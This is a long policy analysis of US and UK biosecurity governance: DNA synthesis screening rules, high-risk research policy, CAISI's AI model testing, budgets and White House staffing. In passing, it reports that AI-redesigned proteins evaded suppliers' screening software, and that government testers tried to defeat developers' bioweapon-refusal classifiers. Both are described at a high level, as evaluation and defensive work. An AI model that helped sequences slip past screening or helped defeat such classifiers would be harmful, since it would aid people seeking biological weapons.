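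The department revised its advice on 13 October 2023. It repeated that suppliers should look for sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins, but added that screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease (Federal Register, 2023). ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes matching advice for makers of benchtop synthesisers, who should identify dangerous sequences before a machine produces them and verify their customers.

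Seventeen days later, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which directed agencies that fund life-science research to make screening a condition of funding. Officials expected this to create "powerful incentives", according to *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (Science|Business). No general law let the government tell private DNA companies whom to serve, but it could control how universities spent grants, and few DNA suppliers would want to lose universities as customers.

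The White House science office, OSTP, published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 29 April 2024. Its broad definition of suppliers covered ordinary DNA companies, cloud laboratories, contract research organisations, and universities that make DNA for their own researchers.

According to Rutgers' *Nucleic acids*, a guide for the university's researchers, from 26 April 2025 suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least three years and protect their data. They also had to publish a statement that they were following the framework. This self-attestation was the buyer's main evidence of compliance. OSTP intended to explore independent audits later, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

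At first, suppliers had to check only sequences of 200 or more nucleotides (letters of the genetic code). That limit was to fall to 50 on 13 October 2026. The lower limit would catch smaller pieces of a dangerous genome, but shorter sequences are also more likely to match something harmless by chance.

### Two missed deadlines

Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, but the framework remained in place. A rule written into grant terms can stay in force after the order that prompted it is revoked. The Biden administration had said that funding agencies had already set the grant condition, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found public documents from NIH and the Department of Energy confirming that those two had done so.

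The condition applied to new grant applications by 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research", which put the framework in doubt again. The order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace it, and 120 days to do the same for the government's policy on dual-use research. Trump wanted the new screening rule to include enforcement terms and asked for action to extend it to buyers without federal funding.

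The two deadlines fell in early August and early September 2025. In July, shortly before the first, the AI Action Plan promised the same enforced screening for federally funded buyers. That month, in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) urged Congress to put the requirement into law. The group feared that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken suppliers' reasons to adopt screening.

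OSTP missed both deadlines. It released the research policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the DNA policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The reasons are unconfirmed, but a shortage of programme money is unlikely to be one, since writing a policy requires little besides officials' time. The delays therefore don't fit well with the idea that biosecurity proposals stall mainly because they lack appropriated funds.

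### Which rules applied in the meantime

For DNA orders, the 2024 framework remained the nominal rule throughout. The Johns Hopkins centre found no explicit mention of rescinding it in the May 2025 order. In early September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still set out the requirements, with a notice that departments would revise or replace them. Suppliers were also still preparing for the stricter standard. Eurofins Genomics warned customers in *US framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening compliance* that checks on short DNA strands would tighten in October 2026.

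How strictly agencies enforced the framework during those 18 months is unconfirmed. In 2025, suppliers had a reason to wait before paying for better screening, because they knew the rule would change but not what would replace it.

The uncertainty grew as October approached. Besides applying the 50-nucleotide limit, suppliers were supposed to start looking for dangerous sequences that one customer had split across several pieces, and for sequences that contribute to disease but don't belong to any regulated pathogen. Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, describes the change as a shift from resemblance to function. Software can compare an order with a list fairly easily, but judging what a sequence does is much harder, and suppliers would reach different answers unless they shared a definition of which functions count. An interagency group had planned to issue guidance on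 this before the deadline, but Ram reported eleven days beforehand that none had appeared.

According to Ram, suppliers "must begin catching" such sequences, but according to the Johns Hopkins centre's summary, they need only "make efforts" towards a way of doing so. Under the softer wording, a supplier could have complied by trying. The difference mattered only briefly because the White House replaced the framework 23 days after the stricter standard took effect.

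The position on high-risk research is less clear. *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a briefing by the law firm Butler Snow, lists the policies that the July 2026 policy replaced, including a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and earlier policies on the same subjects. This suggests that none of them had formally ended before July, but it doesn't establish which ones agencies were applying to new projects.

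### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

Much of the new United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means experiments that make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the policy includes funding bans, compulsory reviews, duties for institutions, a government-wide review body, audits and new limits on international work.

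NIH director Jay Bhattacharya gave the reasoning in the *Wall Street Journal*. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes him as writing that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue". He also wanted risks to be assessed and monitored across all biomedical research, and researchers, institutions and funders to be held accountable for reporting them.

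Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The July policy can cover work on any biological agent if that work could both produce an outcome the government has designated as high-risk and seriously harm society. Butler Snow calls this a broader, risk-based framework. It suits AI-designed organisms better than a list does, because a newly designed virus won't be on any list. But it also makes review harder, because reviewers have to predict what an agent might do instead of looking up its name.

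The Congressional Research Service explains that the policy applies to a project that would create or modify an agent as a result of computer-based work, if the agent meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless the research involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. A university group could therefore train an AI model to design genomes without breaching the policy, but the policy would apply if the group then planned to build a design that met the definition.

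There is a good case for drawing the line there. A design harms nobody until someone makes it, many designs would not work, and a ban on computational research would also block work on vaccines and drugs. But once developers publish a model, anyone can use it, including people with no federal grant. The policy does not apply to those people even when they move to laboratory work, so the remaining barriers are the developers' safeguards and whatever checks DNA suppliers make.

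Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue instructions for carrying out the policy. It is unconfirmed whether all of them did, or whether the review body has its own budget.

### How the November policy works

The DNA policy is formally the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). Two NTI staff members, who approve of the design but want Congress to go further, describe it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients and subrecipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers".

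A university laboratory ordering a gene, for example, chooses a certified supplier, which verifies that the customer is legitimate. If the order is 50 nucleotides or longer, the supplier puts it through a screener verified by NIST, the federal standards agency. The screener sends flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. The supplier sends a separate report if it has concerns it can't resolve, and keeps its records for at least eight years.

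A laboratory that owns a benchtop machine can make DNA without placing an order, so NSTM-6 requires the machine itself to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. NSTM-6 permits limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Those with federal life-science funding | Those with federal life-science funding, including subrecipients |
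| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own public statement | Certification, based on a NIST-verified screener |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on sale, with built-in screening expected from October 2026 | Machine must refuse unauthorised jobs |
| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports them | Screener reports flagged orders; supplier reports unresolved concerns |
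| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Penalties | No comparable penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The penalties are the largest change for universities. NSTM-6 ties compliance to payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, so a university that wrongly claimed to be complying while taking grant money could face a fraud case. A violation can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for more. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. Under the 2024 framework, Rutgers made the scientist leading each project responsible for following the rules, but universities now have a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

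Reaction to the policy was mostly favourable. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key terms vague and worried about sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides.

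Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder that has made DNA screening one of its main causes, shares the worry about short sequences. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call NSTM-6 a big step, but say recent technical advances mean that screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. They are working on ways to check ever shorter fragments. They also accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

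Another gap is that NSTM-6 applies only to new benchtop machines, not those already in laboratories, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out. It encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require either. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their strategy, but as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

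### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The government's leverage comes from its grants, so it has little over buyers who don't receive them. EO 14292 had asked for action on these buyers, and the policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". But NTI finds no detail on how that would happen and no means of enforcing it.

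This matters because a person planning an attack need not work in a federally funded laboratory. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers, which would make dangerous sequences harder for a skilled lone attacker to get. Many suppliers may find it simpler to run one system for everybody. It is unclear from NTI's description how far certification would push them to do so. NTI says that certified suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, but also that a supplier with both federally funded and private customers is not required to screen the private ones. The second statement is probably safer to rely on because it deals directly with private buyers.

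Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. Gammack, the head of a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening also delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. NSTM-6 reduces the advantage of skipping screening for suppliers that want university customers, but not for suppliers whose customers have no federal grants.

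*How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 strategy from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, offers a more hopeful view of partial coverage. It estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers need to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The suppliers that don't screen would matter less if an attacker couldn't identify them. Certification could make them easier to identify, because scientists with grants need to know which suppliers they may use, and a public list of certified companies would also reveal which companies were missing from it.

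The policy's reach abroad is similarly indirect. Gronvall noted that it applies only within the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. This incentive would depend on the size of the American market and would not affect suppliers that don't want to sell there.

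A future administration could also revise NSTM-6, as the current one revised the 2024 framework. Congress could make screening permanent and extend it to private buyers through bills such as S. 3741, and several major US suppliers support doing so. Gammack welcomes a California bill, AB 1864, that seeks similar requirements within the state, but he expects a patchwork of state rules to be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

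### Tests of screening

The effectiveness of a rule that every supplier must screen depends on how well the screening software works. In the best-known test of that software, published in *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign proteins of concern, then checked whether suppliers' software would still recognise the sequences. They ran all the tests on computers.

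Some of the redesigned sequences evaded the software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* stresses that the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous. A redesigned protein may no longer work, and missing one that doesn't work does no harm. The study therefore revealed a weakness in the software but did not show how much it would help an attacker.

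Screening companies quickly wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared, without waiting for a new rule. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz describe a collaboration across several sectors in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. This probably helped, because the people who found the problem were working with people who could fix it. Relying on this approach means assuming that friendly researchers will also find the next weakness first.

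A fix also works only if suppliers install it and keep it up to date. The Hindustan Times article argues that someone must fund regular updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers use them. Monrad and colleagues expect that more fixes will be needed, because AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own may make many current screening procedures inadequate.

A supplier's response to a suspicious order depends partly on whether staff check the customer, take an alert seriously and refuse to ship, so testing the software alone can't show what the supplier would do. Researchers can test the whole response by red-teaming suppliers, which means trying to get an order past them under controlled conditions. IFP cites several red-teaming studies that exposed weaknesses, and concludes that after two decades, voluntary measures still don't provide enough coverage and aren't effective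 enough.

Monrad and colleagues, who wrote that strategy, want 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic red-teaming by 2030, and more than 80% to screen both orders and customers. They campaign for screening and fund work on it, so the targets reflect their priorities. But the targets are measurable, which makes them more useful than a count of suppliers that say they comply. NIST could collect the evidence, because it is supposed to red-team both screeners and suppliers under NSTM-6.

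### Who pays for the testing

The policy requires NIST to write the standards for screening and verification, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, verify screeners, red-team them and the suppliers, and set procedures for reports. NTI quotes the policy as making these duties "subject to the availability of funding". NIST could therefore do less, or do it later, if it lacked the money, and still comply with the policy.

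No new funding for these duties has come to light. 王 writes that NIST doesn't have enough funding for the job, and Endy warned that it must do a great deal in a short time while its funding remains uncertain. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium had already told the government, in its response to Executive Order 14292, that NIST "should be funded and directed" to work with private companies on screening (EBRC, 2025). The consortium was already NIST's partner in this work, so it had an interest in whether NIST was funded. The later policy gave NIST the duties without settling how to fund them.

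NIST does have a head start. EBRC reported that the agency had already produced a test dataset for screening software, that an evaluation had found the dataset effective, and that industry generally supported the pass/fail criteria. Rerunning this standard test should be fairly cheap. Red-teaming the suppliers would probably cost more, because testers would need to design realistic cases, coordinate with law enforcement and repeat the exercise as AI tools improve.

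The policy comes into force in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. NIST's work has to come early because suppliers can't use a verified screener until NIST has verified one, and scientists can't buy from certified suppliers until some exist. If NIST falls behind, the White House could postpone the final stage. It could also accept suppliers' own statements for longer, but that would bring back the main weakness of the 2024 framework. Holding grant recipients to the original date without enough certified suppliers would disrupt ordinary research. A relatively small funding shortfall at NIST could therefore delay a rule that affects all federally funded biology.

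Suppliers and universities will pay for much of the rest. Esvelt expects a heavy additional workload for universities' biosafety officers. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), a commentary from a compliance office at the University of Nevada, Reno, and a consultancy, warned a year earlier that sequence-based rules could overburden institutions with few resources and produce oversight that looks thorough only on paper. The new penalties could make that worse, since a university afraid of losing its grants may put its effort into documenting compliance.

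The case still shows that a government can achieve a lot by attaching conditions to money it already spends. Those conditions turned DNA screening from advice into a requirement with penalties in about three years, despite a change of president and a 15-month delay, and without Congress passing a screening law. They can stop a scientist from using a careless supplier, but they are much less help with defences that somebody has to buy, such as hospital supplies. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spent on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparation for pandemics.

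## Case history: US government model testing and biosecurity staff

Under the AI Action Plan's third biosecurity action, NIST is also supposed to help the government test AI models for biological risk. Unlike the screening duties, this work has an identifiable budget, because Congress allowed NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. But none of that money is reserved for biology. CAISI also has no permanent director, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. The White House, which is supposed to coordinate the agencies, had also lost most of its biosecurity staff.

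### How CAISI gets models to test

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and made it the AI industry's main government contact for testing, including testing related to biological weapons. It also writes voluntary standards and assesses foreign models.

It cannot require developers to provide their models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release, and it still relies on such agreements. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a mid-2026 guide for people considering government jobs, describes voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of security-related capabilities, including biological ones. A developer that disliked the results could withdraw, and developers that have not signed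 do not have to give access.

Few standards agencies employ many people who know how biological weapons work. To fill that gap, the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. They were to design tests and carry out red-teaming together. The weapons laboratories can also handle classified information, which matters in biology because a realistic test may contain dangerous details. No biological assessment published in the taskforce's name has come to light, and it is unconfirmed how active the taskforce remains.

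The public record of CAISI's own biological testing is short:

- In November 2024 it published a joint evaluation, with its British counterpart, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Biology was one of four subjects.
- In December 2024 the two institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1.
- In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that both institutes had tested Claude Opus 4 before release, including for risks from chemical and biological weapons.
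- In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that both had tried to defeat the classifiers it uses to block help with such weapons.

The American office itself described its biological tests only for the first two. For the others, the public has only the developer's statement that testing took place, with little detail. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, but its 2025 report on DeepSeek covered performance, cost, security and censorship, and did not measure how much the models could help with biological weapons.

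AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in early November 2026 that CAISI no longer published its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on particular systems had stopped. CAISI may still be running biological tests and giving the results to developers or security agencies, but outsiders can't tell how many models it has examined or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

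There is no public sign that CAISI tests biological design tools. In October 2024 it asked outside experts how to assess the safety of AI models built for chemistry and biology, but it has not published an evaluation of one. In 2025 CSIS recommended that CAISI begin testing design tools. CAISI's agreements suit companies that keep a language model on their own servers and release it on a planned date. Many design tools come from university groups that publish the weights, so CAISI may have no company to negotiate with. Checking whether a tool's designs work can also require a laboratory, while giving a language model a virology exam requires only a computer.

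### CAISI's budget since 2024

The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash marks an unconfirmed or missing amount. NIST's laboratory programmes are included because its biologists work there. The figures for those programmes exclude projects that members of Congress chose individually.

| Fiscal year and stage | CAISI | NIST laboratory programmes | NIST in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | Up to 10 | 857 | – |
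| 2025, enacted | – | 857 | 1,157 |
| 2026, President's request | – | – | About 832 |
| 2026, House subcommittee | – | – | 1,280 |
| 2026, Senate committee | 6 | – | 1,605 |
| 2026, enacted | Up to 10 | 844 | 1,847 |
| 2027, President's request | 28 | 729 | – |
| 2027, House markup | – | 725 | – |

For 2025, Congress kept funding for NIST's laboratories at the previous year's level, and NIST planned to spend $10 million of its base funding on AI. That amount covered AI research and testing generally, so it doesn't show CAISI's budget.

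The administration asked for a $325 million cut to NIST for 2026, and a House panel instead proposed an increase of nearly $123 million, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The House Appropriations Committee put NIST's total in the final January 2026 agreement at $1.847 billion, about 60% more than the year before.

Very little of that increase reached the laboratories. Congress had rejected the proposed cut, but NIST (2026) showed its advisory committee in June that laboratory funding had fallen from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. In the same account, $405.3 million went to projects that Congress had specified, many of them outside NIST.

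Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, quotes the agreement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, the office that tests models. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI without departing from the agreement. It seems to have spent at least that much, since its June presentation gives CAISI's starting point for 2027 as $11 million.

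The 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding to $28 million, two and a half times as much. It would also cut the laboratories by $115 million, or 14%, and the House markup would cut them slightly more. NIST listed biotechnology among the areas it would try to protect. Neither the House's decision on CAISI's increase nor the final 2027 amount is confirmed.

The extra $17 million is a weak commitment to biosecurity, even if Congress approves it. NIST says the money is meant to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate the market. According to NIST (2026), CAISI's chief of staff presented the office's focus areas in March as the adoption of AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Biological testing could come under secure deployment, but it is not named in the list.

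Congress has been more specific about the biosecurity work it wants than about funding for that work. For 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* named biosecurity as one area of concern and directed NIST to give priority to testing AI capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm. It also told NIST to focus its DNA-screening tools on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The report gave CAISI $6 million for all its work but specified no amount for the screening tools, which NIST was developing under a two-year agreement with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

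CAISI's biological testing has no separate budget line, and none is known for NIST's wider biosecurity work. The $8 million a year that NTI wanted for safety standards in AI and biology would take up four-fifths of CAISI's $10 million.

CAISI's headcount is also unconfirmed for every year since 2024. The $10 million budget gives a rough upper limit of 50 people, assuming each specialist costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads and nothing is spent on computing or laboratory contracts. Those 50 would also have to cover cyber security, foreign models and standards, so the number working on biology is probably small.

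### Who would test for biological risk

AP reports that in April 2026 the administration hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run both CAISI and NIST. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

While Fall was in office, the White House issued an executive order on AI security that left CAISI with little to do. According to Horizon, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber-security agency would lead that test, and NIST would only be consulted. OpenAI and others argued that evaluation belonged in a civilian agency, and Horizon reports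 that the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, regained some influence within weeks.

The order was a response to models that could hack into computer networks, and its test does not cover biology. A model poor at hacking but excellent at virology could fall outside the definition. The government could add a biological test later, and officials have considered who would run one. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP, suggested that the energy and war departments or the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The national laboratories would be well suited to the job because they have the biologists and secure facilities that CAISI lacks, but results from classified tests would be even harder for outsiders to see.

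CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has moved closer to the President. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP that by November the office's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

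Critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the change could bring the office more attention and money. The move may have some benefit for biology, because Kratsios's office also wrote the DNA-screening policy and could connect it with model testing. But a tester that answers to officials who want American models to succeed has less freedom to report that one of those models is dangerous, and the public can't judge whether that is happening while the reports remain unpublished.

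### The White House biosecurity team

The best account of the White House's loss of biosecurity staff is a Washington Post article by Ian Duncan, published in August 2026 and reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Three former officials, two of whom had worked for both Biden and Trump, told Duncan that as many as 30 White House staff were focused on biological security by the end of Biden's term. These staff coordinated the many agencies that deal with biohazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials.

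The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office in January 2025. Three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity. The work fell to a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND, two CIA employees with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor.

Several units also closed or broke up:

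- The White House removed all the staff of its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which dated from 2023. It revived the office in spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa.
- A health-security unit at the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for security policy, shut down, according to two of the former officials.
- Wider reorganisations broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that were responsible for biological threats.

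Some summaries changed these details. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed* placed the closed unit at the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency. It also described the White House staff as researchers, though their job was coordination and advice. Losing coordinators doesn't close a laboratory, but it can slow down a policy that needs several agencies to agree.

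Research agencies have also lost staff. *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website* (Van Beusekom, 2026) reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had lost roughly 20% of its workforce since January 2025. Its infectious-disease institute, NIAID, had told staff to delete the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, and employees expected it to give both subjects lower priority. About a third of the institute's $6.6 billion budget supported work on dangerous pathogens and other emerging threats. A research programme could therefore lose staff and direction while its appropriation stayed about the same.

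The White House did not answer the Post's questions about staffing. An official said its commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and that it had been developing policy for over a year, including in the AI Action Plan. The official also said that the Biden-era screening policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the staff devoted to it. That is a reasonable point about results, and the later screening policy is stricter, but the official did not dispute that the team had shrunk.

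Officials were also getting help from a company they might one day need to regulate. The Post, citing one person familiar with the meetings, reported that OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risk with the White House and half a dozen agencies. OpenAI had hosted more than 50 government experts at a meeting in July 2025, and it wanted to give officials a version of its model for biological defence, called Rosalind. Officials can learn from such briefings about abilities the government has not tested. But OpenAI chooses what to present and has a product to offer, so the government needs its own specialists to challenge what it hears.

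### Changes since August

In September the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* was more cautious about the reorganisation, noting that presidents have organised biodefence in different ways since 1918 and that a reorganisation alone is weak evidence of lower preparedness. Trump had moved pandemic preparedness into the NSC, which already handled other biodefence work, and the Atlantic Council thought the old arrangement had split that work. It still concluded that the White House had too few biodefence officials, and wanted more at the NSC under the national security adviser. Its figures came from the Post, so they don't independently confirm the article.

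The White House released the overdue DNA policy on 5 November, eleven weeks after the article. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, and has asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks. Politico had reported in August that the White House was starting an initiative involving its cyber-security office and a senior health official. Any of these could lead to more biosecurity work, but none is known to have added biosecurity specialists. No one has published a current figure for the White House team.

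### How far staffing explains the late policies

A shortage of specialists plausibly explains part of the delay. Trump ordered the new screening and research policies in May 2025, after the cuts had begun. Officials then had to define which sequences were dangerous, settle the duties of several agencies and hear objections from suppliers and universities. A small group of temporary staff would do this slowly, particularly if people left before the work was finished. The Biden White House had a larger team and published its screening framework six months after the order that called for it.

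The timing also fits another explanation, that the White House may have had enough staff to finish the two overdue policies once senior officials cared about them. Trump's advisers at first concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development, and the Post dates their change of approach to spring 2026, when new models proved able to hack into networks. Both policies came out later that year. If lack of staff had been the main obstacle, the White House would probably have rebuilt its team before finishing them, and there is no evidence that it did.

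These explanations overlap, since an administration that cared little about biosecurity would probably cut the staff and let the deadlines pass. Telling them apart would require knowing who worked on each draft and where it was held up, which the record doesn't show. Disagreement over what to restrict could have caused delays at any staffing level, and some scientists still consider the research policy vague.

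The two headcounts are inexact and hard to compare. The earlier figure, "as many as" 30, is a peak and includes people focused on biological security, while the later figure of zero excludes anyone who also worked on other things. An official who spent four days a week on biosecurity would be included in the first count but not the second. Staffing probably fell steeply, because four former officials described the fall and the White House did not deny it, but its exact size is unknown.

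The former officials understandably asked for anonymity because they feared professional retaliation, but readers therefore can't check what each of them saw. People who have left a team may also be inclined to think it can't manage without them. Those who served both presidents are harder to dismiss as partisans. But the officials know most about the White House, and their accounts give little information about how many capable people remain at NIST, CDC or the national laboratories.

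A small White House team can finish a policy document if the President wants it, but carrying out the policy takes longer and needs more people. NIST still has to prepare its screening tests, under a director who is also running CAISI.

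## Case histories: the United Kingdom and the European Union

Britain still has a central biosecurity team of the kind that the White House lost. The team sits in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, and runs a strategy that has outlasted two prime ministers. In October 2026 ministers also announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, a larger public sum for AI and biology than any in the American budget records. They did not say who will run the lab, where it will be or how many years the money covers. The European Union has proposed a law on DNA screening and has a large health emergency authority, but it set up and funded that authority before most of the debate about AI and biology began.

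### The Biological Security Strategy of 2023

Rishi Sunak's government published the UK Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. It covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks, and sets 15 outcomes for 2030, each with an owner. For example, the Cabinet Office is responsible for the national picture of outbreaks, the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) for surveillance, and the Ministry of Defence for microbial forensics (working out where an organism came from and whether someone engineered it). Few of the American proposals assign responsibility so completely.

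The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported that an investment of £1.5 billion a year accompanied the strategy, but how much of that was new is unconfirmed. A total that large probably includes the laboratories, border inspections and vaccine stocks the government was already paying for, so it can't be used to measure how much funding the strategy added.

The UK government's first commitments were modest. It planned to "scope the development of" a Biothreats Radar, make it easier for departments to share data, develop a publicity campaign and set up a council to talk to the biotechnology industry. In its *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026), the government says it delivered "100% of the short-term commitments". That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of better defences, because officials could meet the Radar commitment without building the Radar.

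Labour adopted the strategy after winning the 2024 election. A ministerial statement that October, republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2024), listed a lead minister, a senior official in charge, the Cabinet Office team, a prototype of the radar, and pilots for a national surveillance network. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* called the strategy world-leading but argued that the country had "not yet established the comprehensive response needed".

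In July 2026, Christopher East published a review of the strategy's implementation for the Council on Strategic Risks, an American security institute. According to Homeland Security Newswire, East sees the strategy as an implicit case of deterrence by denial, discouraging attacks by making them unlikely to succeed. He also recalls that the council said in 2023 that the strategy was an important step but would need "sustained attention on implementation".

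The most detailed record of that implementation is the UK government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), which ministers published on 14 July. The table draws on this report.

| Commitment | Reported by July 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| A real-time Biothreats Radar | 14 departments and agencies use it | Automated detection; sharing of classified data |
| Rapid sequencing for respiratory patients at up to 30 NHS trusts | 18 sites active | 30 sites, up to 20 of them running all year |
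| Wastewater monitoring | 31 sites, testing for 12 priority pathogens | Pilots in transport and hospitals; air sampling in busy places |
| A national pandemic exercise | Exercise Pegasus, the largest in British history | Published findings, in winter 2026 |
| Microbial forensics | A first shared tool and draft procedures | An initial working capability, in 2027 |
| Mass testing | A laboratory designed to process 13,000 samples in eight hours | Full commissioning |
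| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | A survey of how widely suppliers and users follow the voluntary guidance | A decision on whether to make it law |
| Cleaning up a contaminated site | An initial capability for small and medium incidents | More exercises and tests of new equipment |

The Biothreats Radar combines data that departments already hold with public sources, so that officials can see which outbreaks need attention. The CDC project with almost the same name sequences samples. Officials tested the Biothreats Radar during Exercise Pegasus and used it in 2026 when hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic. About three years passed between the promise to scope the tool and its use in an emergency. Its usefulness depends on the data departments supply, and the government's searchable catalogue of pathogen data had 49 entries in July, with more than 70 still to be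 added.

Britain's hospital sequencing is closer to what CDC has in mind. The NHS sites use metagenomic sequencing and reach a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. Eight large hospital sites also send data to UKHSA for national analysis. Between October 2025 and March 2026, this system found a suspected disease-causing microbe in over 90% of about 900 samples. This is good evidence that the method works for patients already ill in hospital, but it doesn't show how soon the network would detect a new pathogen spreading outside hospitals.

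Britain's work on forensics is small. The defence ministry's laboratory, Dstl, leads a consortium that has commissioned £1.5 million of research and run its first computer exercise in detecting genetic engineering, with Canadian help. The Belfer Center group wants the United States to turn FELIX, its own research on detecting genetic engineering, into a permanent service. Britain expects to declare a first version of such a service next year.

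Britain has made much less progress on rules. Screening of DNA orders is still voluntary there, while it has been a condition of federal research grants in the United States since 2025. On AI, ministers plan only to "scope options to legislate" against the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology when parliamentary time allows.

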